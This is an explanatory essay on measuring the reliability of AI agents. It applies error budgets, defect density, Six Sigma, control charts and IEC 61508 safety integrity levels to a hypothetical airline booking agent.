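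Google sets different SLOs for different groups of requests, such as 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for free users. An agent's operator can similarly set different targets for failures according to the harm they cause. Suppose the airline keeps the 99% SLO for ordinary mistakes and allows one severe failure in 100,000 requests. That allows 0.3 severe failures in 30 days, or one every 100 days. The first severe failure in any month exceeds that month's budget more than threefold, so the burn rate gives no early warning. Google similarly notes that it may be worth investigating every failure of rare, high-value requests, but that the alert comes too late to prevent the failure. A month without a severe failure is also weak evidence that the agent meets its target, since an agent that fails three times as often as the target allows would still have such a month about 40% of the time.

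Some people would object to any budget for severe failures, because a budget is meant to be spent. Google's books recommend spending error budgets to release features faster, and they treat a service that greatly exceeds its target as a missed opportunity. That makes sense when a failure means that a page doesn't load. But a passenger who loses a seat on a full flight gets nothing from the airline's faster releases, and the airline has no obvious right to trade that passenger's seat for them.

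The usual answer is that any airline running the agent accepts some rate of severe failures, whether or not it sets a number, and a stated limit at least lets people argue about that rate. This answer and the objection that a budget permits failures both seem right to me as far as they go. The airline can satisfy both by keeping the number as a ceiling and dropping the permission to use it up. Google does something similar for privacy. If a contacts app fails to show some profile pictures, engineers fix it quickly while the service keeps running. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down.

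The equivalent for the booking agent would be to remove its ability to cancel tickets after the first wrongful cancellation, regardless of how much of the ordinary error budget is left. It would keep handling seat requests while engineers investigate.

### How organisations approve changes

Google similarly limits what its own agents may do. The agents that respond to outages at first need human approval for each action. They may act alone only in well-defined situations, after they have shown high precision. Each proposed action also goes through a risk check that accounts for the remaining error budget. Google tests the agents every night on recent real incidents before releasing new versions.

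Surveys suggest that other companies are divided over how far to trust automated tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of 140 people. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed certain low-risk changes to live systems based on automated evaluations alone, and another 24% were working towards this within a year. Together these groups made up 56%, down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

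The size of the drop is doubtful. Both surveys drew on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the respondents differed each time. More of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI, although the share also fell among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%. Even in a random sample of this size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which looks more like a change in respondents than in the market. In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times republished, the figure was about two-thirds, and only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

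Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems on their own if the right safeguards were in place. Caylent sells cloud services, and few people would say no to a question worded to assume the right safeguards.

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release knew of at least one case in the previous year in which an agent or other language-model feature passed the tests and then failed a customer. A company with one bad release in a thousand would count the same as one with ten in ten, so this figure is not a failure rate. But it suggests that organisations still need to measure failures after release, even when an agent has passed its tests.

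Where mistakes are expensive, some companies leave the last step to people. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives two examples. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations, and engineers review them and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, agents help prepare credit memos, but staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica adds that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. An airline could not afford to have someone approve all 20,000 of the booking agent's daily actions, but it could require approval for cancellations and leave seat changes to the agent.

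## Defects per thousand lines of code

Uptime targets and error budgets count failures that happen in use. Software teams also count the mistakes in the code itself, whether or not anyone has run into them yet. The usual measure is

defect density = known defects / thousands of lines of code.

A program of 50,000 lines with 100 known defects has a density of 2.

The measure counts only known defects. Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, quote a warning from the engineers' association IEEE that a low density can mean either a good product or a poor search for defects. The IEEE advises checking first whether the inspections were adequate, and crediting the product only if they were.

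The density also depends on when the team counts defects. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* reports 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines at Microsoft during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product, a 20- to 40-fold difference. The count rises again after release as users report problems.

Teams also disagree about what a defect is. Bugayenko found between 40 and 227 issues per thousand lines of code in six of his own open-source projects. People open issues to ask questions and request features as well as to report bugs, so these figures are a poor measure of how often the code is wrong.

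### Where the familiar figures come from

Several figures below appear in Bugayenko's slides. Others come from *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), a software tester's blog post, and from Embedded Muse (2000), a newsletter for programmers. The Shuttle figures use counts from *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), a magazine article about the team that wrote the spacecraft's flight software, and from Orr (2015), a presentation on that software's errors.

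| Per 1,000 lines | What the figure describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | "Typical" code, credited to the Software Engineering Institute | Repeated estimate |
| 20–60 | Fixes under normal practice, from Cobb and Mills (1990) | Estimate |
| 15–50 | Delivered code, from McConnell | Rule of thumb |
| 1–25 | Delivered code, from McConnell (2004) | Rule of thumb |
| 10–20 | Microsoft code in testing | Company figure, repeated |
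| 0.5 | Microsoft code after release | Company figure, repeated |
| 6.6 | Shuttle errors found before the first flight | Count |
| 0.002 | Shuttle errors in each of three later versions | Count |

McConnell's two ranges probably come from different editions of his book. He presents them as average industry experience and adds that projects with ten times as many errors tend not to be reported, perhaps because nobody finishes them. The true average could therefore be higher than either range.

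In *Software Quality Metrics* (2021), Capers Jones, another widely quoted authority, rejects the unit and calls lines of code a hazardous basis for comparison. He prefers function points, which measure how much a program does for its users, and defect removal efficiency, the share of defects that a team removes before release. His own data are hard to assess. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, whom Bugayenko quotes, describe one of Jones's benchmarks as "reportedly" based on large amounts of commercial data. Good data are scarce in any case because, as Jones writes in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, most companies do not measure what their repairs cost.

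The Coverity scans of open-source projects are real measurements, but they count only the suspicious patterns that software can find without running the code. Coverity can find a misuse of memory, but it cannot tell that a program calculates the wrong fare. Even so, Nachiappan Nagappan and Thomas Ball found in 2005 that such counts correlate with the density of defects found in testing.

The Shuttle has the best records. Its contractor logged every fault recognised at any stage, including those reviewers found before the software was built, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). The flight software had about 420,000 lines. Fishman reports one error in each of the last three versions and 17 in total across the last 11. For comparison, he gives a figure of 5,000 errors for commercial programs, but this is an estimate.

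The low defect density after release came after engineers had fixed many errors. Orr counts 2,764 reports from before the first flight that engineers judged to be errors. Dividing that count by the software's later size gives 6.6 per thousand lines, but the true density was probably higher because the software was smaller then.

The finished software also had defects, contrary to Fishman's claim. *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* (2014), a blog post by a veteran of NASA projects, cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's count of 16 errors of the highest severity in the first ten years. Eight stayed in the flight code, and operators avoided the commands that might trigger them. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how NASA also granted formal waivers to fly with known errors. One bug from 1989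 didn't disrupt communications in flight until 2009, so Fishman's count presumably missed it.

Yet United Space Alliance (2001), the contractor at the time, reported that no critical error had ever been discovered in flight. This is consistent with Leveson, because a severe defect causes no failure until the conditions that trigger it occur. Defect density is therefore a poor guide to how often software fails. Fenton and Neil argue that attempts to equate the two fail empirical tests, though the National Research Council's 1996 case study treats them as proportional.

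### Defects in AI-generated code

The most useful recent evidence on AI-written code comes from counting repairs rather than defects per line. Programmers propose changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which take effect when merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared merged pull requests by five coding agents with those by people in popular open-source projects. The study looked for later bug fixes that touched the same files within 30 days, then used a language model to judge whether each one repaired the original change. A human check confirmed 90% of the fixes the model identified.

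Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents probably did worse, but the gap could be small. The comparison did not assign tasks at random, and it missed any defect that went unnoticed for a month. The agents also date from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

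Merge rates are easier to collect but less informative. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers merged 76.8% of 31,268 agent pull requests and 82.8% of 6,135 human ones. But a rejected change is not necessarily defective. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

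The choice of projects can reverse the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to files that configure servers and networks. One group of agents had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than people's overall, but 4 points lower within the same projects.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) directly compared defects and security weaknesses in the two kinds of code, using standard classifications. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused constructs and leftover debugging code, while the human code was harder to maintain. High-severity security flaws were more common in the AI code.

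Security benchmarks alone cannot establish a difference between models and programmers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that these benchmarks typically test generated code without a matched human sample. If a model writes a vulnerable program in a third of the tasks, we still need to know how often programmers would do so in the same tasks.

### Why the density misleads

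Longer code has a lower defect density even when it contains the same number of defects. Suppose a person solves a task in 300 lines and an agent solves it in 1,000, with three defects each. The person's code has 10 defects per thousand lines and the agent's has 3.

Agent and human changes can differ enough in length to affect this comparison. In the study of configuration files, the median human change had 71 lines, while the medians for two groups of agents were 247 and 302. As an illustration, if an agent's changes were 3.5 times as long as human ones, as in the first of these groups, and needed fixing 1.6 times as often, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the agent's defect density would be less than half the human one. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, by contrast, agent changes were smaller than human ones, which would make the agents look worse per line.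 To address this problem, the configuration study also reports flaws per configuration touched.

Size also distorts comparisons of code written by people. In 1984 Victor Basili and Barry Perricone were surprised to find that larger modules were less error-prone than smaller ones, and later studies found something similar for classes and files.

Reviewers also find more defects where they look harder, and they don't look equally hard at everyone's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes meant to make software faster and found that a third party approved 35% of those by agents and 53% of those by people. Maintainers merged almost all the approved changes from both groups. At the data company Airbyte, the pattern was reversed. Third parties approved 72 of 169 agent changes but only 17 of 162 human ones, and the human authors mostly merged their own work without approval. A defect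 count from Airbyte would therefore partly reflect whose work someone else had reviewed.

Better search tools can raise the measured defect density of code that nobody has changed. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in existing open-source projects and rated about 6,200 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact serious. Anthropic sells the model, but most of these flaws were evidently in the code before the search. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. If people use such a tool to search new AI code but not the old human code they compare it with, the AI code will look unfairly bad.

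Finally, the density gives every defect the same weight, so a leftover debugging message counts as much as a flaw that lets strangers read passengers' passport numbers. This can be misleading. In a study by Parastoo Mohagheghi and colleagues, software components that a company reused had fewer defects per line than others, but a larger share of those defects were of the highest severity.

### Wrong actions per thousand

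The equivalent measure for an agent is wrong actions per thousand actions. The booking agent takes 20,000 actions a day and gets 50 requests wrong. If we assume one wrong action in each of those requests, it makes 2.5 wrong actions per thousand, which is well within McConnell's range for defects per thousand lines of delivered software.

That comparison means very little, because a defect is a lasting property of a program, while a wrong action is an event. Suppose again that all of the agent's failures fall on infant tickets because of one missing instruction. The airline could count that as one defect or as 1,500 wrong actions a month, and adding the instruction would prevent them all. Wrong actions per thousand is a failure rate, comparable to the probability of failure per demand.

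Extra actions also lower this rate, just as extra lines of code lower defects per thousand lines. If the agent looked up every booking twice and took 40 actions per request, its rate would fall to 1.25 per thousand, but the same 50 passengers a day would get the wrong result. A better unit is an action that changes something outside the agent, such as issuing a ticket, charging a card or sending a confirmation. Suppose three of the 20 actions per request do this, and one of the three is wrong in each request the agent gets wrong. The rate is then 50 in 3,000, or 16.7 per thousand, and extra look-ups no longer lower it.

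Even this unit doesn't capture omissions. An agent that never mentions the change fee may have taken no wrong action, so the airline still needs to count the requests that were handled wrongly. Users of Six Sigma, a quality method that counts defects per million opportunities, have to make a similar choice about what to count.

The kind of request may be the closest replacement for the line of code when counting lasting defects. The airline could list the kinds of request its agent should handle, such as name corrections, infant tickets and changes after a missed connection, and count those the agent regularly gets wrong. This resembles Jones's function points, because it measures what the system does for users instead of how much text it takes. The count would not change when more families fly during the holidays. But the list will never be complete, and the airline would have to decide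 how often the agent must fail at a kind of request before that kind counts as a defect.

Agents also correct some of their own errors. Software teams count a defect that they fix before release in the development figure but not in the release figure, and an agent's errors can be counted the same way. Suppose the booking agent makes 200 wrong actions a day and corrects 150 of them before they affect anything outside it. It makes 10 errors per thousand actions and leaves 2.5 uncorrected, so its removal efficiency is 75%. Microsoft's two figures imply a removal efficiency of about 95% to 98%.

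The airline should record the lower rate because it reflects what passengers experience, and the higher rate because it shows how much depends on the agent catching its own mistakes. A new model that made the same errors but caught only half of them would leave 100 uncorrected errors a day instead of 50.

An error that has already affected someone should count even if the agent later repairs it. If the agent cancels the wrong seat and tries to rebook it a minute later, another customer may already have taken it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues follow the same principle. In their data, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, but they still count these as fixes because the faults had already reached the shared code.

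### Proofs from an unreliable author

Code from an error-prone author can still be dependable if something reliable checks it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes this argument for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. A language model may write nonsense, but a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model then has to try again.

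In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this works on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Testing every input is impossible, since a 1,000-byte file can have 256^1000 different contents, so Claude had to prove that no permitted input could make the program crash.

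The proofs cover 239 test entry points in those libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs apply to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover code that the tests never call. They also exclude problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

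The work produced about 180 million lines of proof. Defect density doesn't apply to these lines, because the checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code.

The remaining risk lies in what people ask the model to prove. An image library could be proved never to crash and still turn every picture upside down. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He adds that the models of the processor and of Linux also need checking. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, rightly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying what they should show.

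In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal without modifying it. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At the rates in McConnell's range, ordinary software of that length would contain between 26 and 650 errors. These lines presumably get much closer scrutiny, and many errors in them would not affect the conclusions, but a defect count would still be informative here.

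The airline could use the same approach for some severe failures. It could put ordinary software between the agent and the reservation system, and prove that this software refuses to cancel any ticket that does not belong to the logged-in passenger. Even if the agent made as many mistakes as before, it could not cancel another passenger's ticket, provided the login and the ownership records are correct. The agent could still cancel the wrong booking for a passenger who has two.

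## Six Sigma and defects per million opportunities

Six Sigma is a quality method that Motorola developed in the 1980s to reduce manufacturing defects. It measures failure in defects per million opportunities (DPMO), where an opportunity is a chance to make a defect:

DPMO = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit).

If a factory makes 500 circuit boards with 200 solder joints each and finds 20 bad joints, it has 20 defects in 100,000 opportunities, or 200 DPMO.

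The method began with Bill Smith, a Motorola engineer who noticed that products failed more often in use than their final tests predicted. John Ramberg reported in Quality Digest in 2000 that Smith blamed the growing complexity of products, which gave them more opportunities to fail, and manufacturing processes that drifted from their targets. According to an interview in Process Excellence Network's *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma*, Smith took his ideas to the chief executive in 1985, and Motorola began training engineers in them the next year, eventually training 14,000.

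### Where 3.4 defects per million comes from

Sigma (σ) is the symbol for the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a factory cuts rods that must be within 0.6 mm of a target length. If the lengths follow a normal distribution centred on the target with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, each limit is three standard deviations from the target, and the factory has a three-sigma process. If it reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 mm, it has a six-sigma process.

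A centred six-sigma process makes about two defective rods per billion. The method's well-known figure of 3.4 per million is about 1,700 times as high because Motorola assumed that the average could drift by 1.5 standard deviations towards one of the limits.

| Sigma level | DPMO if centred | DPMO after a drift of 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 66,811 |
| 4 | 63 | 6,210 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 233 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

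The last column follows *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction* (Weltman and Swink, 2015), which found that 19 of 26 books with such tables had left out defects beyond the farther limit. The omission lowers the two-sigma figure slightly, from 308,770 to 308,537, and has no visible effect at six sigma.

To give a process a sigma level, practitioners usually run the calculation backwards from its failure rate:

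sigma level = Φ⁻¹(1 − DPMO / 1,000,000) + 1.5.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The booking agent gets 5% of requests wrong, which is 50,000 DPMO. That corresponds to 1.6 standard deviations, and adding 1.5 gives a score of 3.1 sigma. An agent that failed on half of its requests would still score 1.5 sigma.

### The dispute over the drift

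Ramberg defends the allowance for drift on the grounds that no factory can keep a process exactly on target. He adds that engineers tend to measure the spread within short samples, which miss the variation that new operators, materials and conditions add later. He concedes that 1.5 standard deviations may be a bit large.

Mikel Harry, who developed the programme with Smith, argues on iSixSigma that the 1.5 corrects for error in estimating a process's capability from limited data, and that the average does not literally move. The correction depends on the amount of data and the risk an engineer accepts, and he says it is typically about 1.5.

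Both arguments support some allowance, but not the same one for every process. Wheeler (2026), in *The Problem With Sigma Levels*, calls the shift "completely without foundation in either theory or practice". Some of his clients' processes have moved by eight or nine standard deviations, and one by up to 30.

The allowance makes even less sense for an agent, because a booking is either right or wrong and has no length that could drift towards a limit. Taken literally, the drift would raise the booking agent's failure rate from 5% to 44%. In practice, the extra 1.5 only inflates the score.

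DPMO is easier to defend than the sigma level. The airline needs to count mistakes, and the blog post *more prevaricating about sigma* (2009) credits the statistician Roger Hoerl with pointing out that traditional measures of process capability left them out. It also credits him with making a strong case for a measure like DPMO.

Wheeler thinks extrapolation is a more serious problem than the drift. He fitted three standard curves to the same 250 measurements, the largest of which was 27, and used each curve to estimate how many items would exceed 39.5. The estimates were 1,870, 257 and 39 per million. From the measurements alone, he could conclude only that the rate was below about 19,000 per million. He calculates that an estimate accurate to 100 per million needs at least 48,000 measurements.

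Claims about agents can have the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Lyzr in which several language models vote on each step, and reports 3.4 DPMO. An appendix shows that this figure comes from a formula rather than a count of defects. The formula assumes that each model errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. For the 13 votes in question, it gives about 1 DPMO, so 3.4 looks more like the Six Sigma target than a result.

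Patel and colleagues also report that errors by models from different families have a correlation of about 0.08. With that value, their own formula for correlated errors gives about 4,000 DPMO. An agent with that error rate would complete 20 actions without a mistake about 92% of the time.

### How the choice of opportunity changes the score

The airline can raise the booking agent's sigma level without improving the agent. The table assumes, as before, that each of the 50 requests the agent gets wrong in a day contains one wrong action. The second row assumes that staff check five details of every request (passenger, flight, date, charge and confirmation) and find one wrong detail in each failed request.

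| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities per day | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request | 1,000 | 50,000 | 3.1 |
| A detail of a request | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3.8 |
| An action | 20,000 | 2,500 | 4.3 |
| An action, if the agent takes 40 per request | 40,000 | 1,250 | 4.5 |

The score for severe failures is even more flattering. A rate of one severe failure per 10,000 requests is five per million actions, or 5.9 sigma. Requests are the best unit for comparing agents because passengers determine the number of requests.

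### Multiplying the success rates of steps

Smith's point about complexity applies directly to agents, since a request with more steps has more opportunities to go wrong. Six Sigma measures this with rolled throughput yield (RTY), the probability that an item passes through every step without a defect or any rework. If the steps have yields y₁ to yₙ,

RTY = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ.

If the booking agent gets each action right 99% of the time, the probability that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel does the same calculation for a ten-step workflow. The workflow has a 35% chance of finishing without a failure if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and a 99% chance if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time.

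The calculation also works in reverse. For 99.9% of requests to pass without an error, each action may fail with probability

1 − 0.999^(1/20) ≈ 0.00005,

or 50 DPMO. The booking agent makes 2,500 wrong actions per million, so it would have to make 50 times fewer. If it reached 3.4 DPMO per action, it would get about two requests wrong a month instead of 1,500.

Multiplying average yields assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Mungel warns that shared faults, such as a failed login service, can dominate the result. With 1% of actions wrong, the share of requests without an error could be anywhere from 80%, if no request contains two errors, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of requests. Assuming independence gives 82%, which is close to the bottom of this range, so multiplying yields will usually underestimate the share of error-free requests when errors cluster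 on difficult requests.

The airline can avoid this assumption by measuring each step's yield only among requests in which every earlier step went right. The product of these yields is then exact whether or not the errors are independent, but someone has to grade the individual steps of many requests.

An agent's success rate can be higher than even an exact RTY, because agents can notice and repair their own errors. Suppose again that the booking agent makes 200 wrong actions a day, 1% of the total, and corrects 150 of them before they do any harm. If errors are independent, 82% of requests contain no error, another 13% contain only errors that the agent repairs, and 5% end wrongly. The airline's success rate of 95% counts the first two groups together.

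Ramberg describes a similar omission in manufacturing. A supplier records a component as complete when it first ships, and nobody records that it came back for repair. The 13% would matter to the airline even if every repair worked, because repairs take time.

Some errors have the opposite effect and make every later action wrong. If the agent opens the wrong passenger's booking at its third action, the remaining 17 actions are also wrong, even if it carries them out competently. If all 50 failed requests went this way, the agent would make 900 wrong actions a day instead of 50. Its score per action would fall from 4.3 sigma to 3.2, although the same number of passengers would have the wrong booking. Counting only the first uncorrected error in each request avoids this problem.

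### Finding the weakest step

RTY is more useful for finding where an agent fails than for predicting how often. Suppose the airline divides the agent's work into five stages and measures the success rate of each stage on requests with no errors in earlier stages. The agent finds the correct booking 99.8% of the time, understands the request 99%, finds suitable flights 99.7%, applies the fare rules 97%, and makes and confirms the change 99.4%. Multiplying these rates gives the same 95% as before.

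About 30 of the 50 daily failures then begin with the fare rules. Handling those rules perfectly would raise the success rate to 97.9%, while perfecting the other four stages would raise it only to 97%. The airline might do best to calculate fares with ordinary software instead of the language model.

A stage with few failures can be more urgent to fix than one with many. The agent opens the wrong booking only twice a day here, but that mistake could easily get another passenger's ticket cancelled.

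### Why a process has to be stable first

Ramberg calls stability critical, because without it engineers cannot predict what a process will do or state probabilities for it. If a new model reduced the booking agent's success rate from 97% to 93% halfway through a month, the month's average would be 95%, or 3.1 sigma. That figure would match neither the old agent (3.4) nor the new one (3.0) and would be a poor forecast for the next month.

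An agent's behaviour can change with its prompts, model, tools, search sources, user feedback and refusal rules, as Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. She argues that operators should monitor a deployed model as a process over time, using statistical process control, the branch of statistics behind Six Sigma. Successive interactions also affect one another, so formulas for independent trials may not hold.

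### Control charts

A control chart helps separate a process's ordinary variation from a real change. In its basic form, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, engineers plot a measurement over time and investigate when it is more than three standard deviations from its usual average.

The booking agent averages 50 failures a day. If each request fails independently with a probability of 5%, the standard deviation is

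√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9,

which puts the limits at about 29 and 71. A day with 60 failures needs no special explanation, and staff who searched for one would probably be wasting their time. A day with 75 does need one. A stable agent would cross the limits by chance only about once a year.

Basic charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 6%, the count would reach 71 on only about 8% of days, so the airline would wait 12 days on average for an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example in which the average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation and the basic chart misses it entirely.

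The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is meant for such cases because it adds up small excesses from day to day:

S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's failures − 55).

The 55 is halfway between the old average of 50 and the average of 60 that the airline wants to detect. If the alarm sounds when S exceeds 22, the chart would take about five days to detect the rise and would give roughly one false alarm a year.

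Both calculations assume that the airline knows the outcome of every request. If it doesn't, it can use an imperfect judge model instead. The judge assumed earlier, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good requests, would flag 64 requests a day at a failure rate of 5% and 73 at 6%. Both counts are too high, but the increase still shows that the failure rate has risen, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

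A change in either the agent or the passengers' requests can set off an alarm. In the earlier example of infant tickets, the school holidays doubled the number of failures without any change to the agent. To tell which has changed, the airline can run a fixed set of test requests every day and chart those results separately. If only the chart of live requests moves, the mix of requests has probably changed. If both charts move, the cause is probably a change in the agent or its tools.

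The limits for the test set should come from repeated runs rather than the formula above. With 200 test requests and a 5% failure rate, an average of 10 fail each day. If every request has the same chance of failing, anything from 1 to 19 failures is normal. But if the same 10 requests fail every day and the others never do, an 11th failure is a sign of change.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that without a measured baseline for the random variation in a model's text, an engineer can't tell whether a change has reduced that variation or only hidden it.

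A baseline is hard to choose for agents that learn from their surroundings. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Control limits fixed early in the run produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits recalculated from the previous 200 steps avoided most of these. They detected a sudden change in one agent's behaviour but largely missed a change spread over 800 steps, because the limits moved along with it. The other agents' accuracy slowly fell during that gradual change.

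Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. For the booking agent, the airline could keep the limits fixed between releases and reset them only after deliberately making and testing a change. If the model provider updated the model without notice and the agent got worse, the airline could still detect the decline using the old limits.

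## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

A control chart shows a decline only after it has affected some passengers. Where a failure could kill people, engineers usually add separate equipment that acts when the normal controls fail, such as a valve that shuts off the gas when the pressure in a tank rises too far. IEC 61508, the source of the earlier definitions of random and systematic failure, sets out how dependable this equipment must be. It uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

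### From a hazard to a level

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how engineers set a safety integrity level (SIL). They list the ways in which the equipment and its ordinary controls could cause harm, and estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. They then compare this risk with what the company, its regulators or society will accept. If the risk is too high, they can reduce it with stronger walls, emergency procedures or safety functions. A safety function is a particular action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as closing one valve when one sensor reads too high. The amount of risk reduction engineers assign to the function determines its SIL.

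A SIL therefore applies to one function, not to a whole system. Lundteigen compares a SIL to the weight of snow a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.

One of Lundteigen's examples is a function that may fail no more than once in 200 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If a dangerous situation arises once a year,

accident rate = demands per year × probability of failure on demand = 1 × 0.005,

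or one accident in 200 years. The function makes accidents 200 times rarer, and engineers call this number its risk reduction factor.

### Two scales for two kinds of use

IEC 61508 uses two measures of a safety function's reliability. PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails on demand, applies in low-demand mode, where the function has to act no more than once a year on average. PFH, the average number of dangerous failures per hour, applies in high-demand mode, where the function has to act more often, and in continuous mode, where it is part of normal operation, as in much railway signalling.

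| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

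The standard needs two scales because a rarely used part can break without anyone noticing. A valve may stick months before the pressure next rises, so PFDavg depends on how often staff test it. For a single part with a constant rate λ of hidden dangerous failures and a test every τ hours,

PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2,

because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. A valve that sticks once in a million hours and gets a test once a year has a PFDavg of about 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. Testing it twice a year halves that figure.

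When demands are frequent, one soon follows after the valve sticks, so almost every dangerous failure leads to an accident and the failure rate is the better measure. The limits on the two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on a tenth of them allows about one accident every ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is close to the SIL 1 limit for PFH.

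Writers on AI often state the SIL 4 figure loosely. Rabanser and colleagues give it as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without specifying whether this is per demand or per hour. That is stricter than SIL 4's upper limit of 10⁻⁴ if it is per demand, but only meets the limit for SIL 1 if it is per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. That is near the strict end of the band, and a function that failed once in 12,000 years would also qualify. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

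### A guard for the booking agent

Suppose the airline puts a guard between the booking agent and the reservation system, like the ordinary software suggested earlier for stopping wrongful cancellations. The guard checks every proposed change against fixed rules and blocks any change that would do serious harm. The airline can apply the arithmetic in IEC 61508 to this guard, although the standard itself would not cover it. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which does not include the loss of a seat.

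We now use the agent's assumed rate of severe failures, one in 10,000 requests, as its rate of harmful proposals. At 365,000 requests a year, the guard faces about 36 demands a year. It therefore operates in high-demand mode, and the low-demand scale does not apply. The next table shows what happens if the airline uses that scale anyway.

| Severe failures that the airline tolerates | Harmful proposals that the guard may miss | SIL on the low-demand scale (wrong) | PFH | SIL on the high-demand scale (right) |
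|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 1 in 365 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| One in 100 years | 1 in 3,650 | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| One in 1,000 years | 1 in 36,500 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

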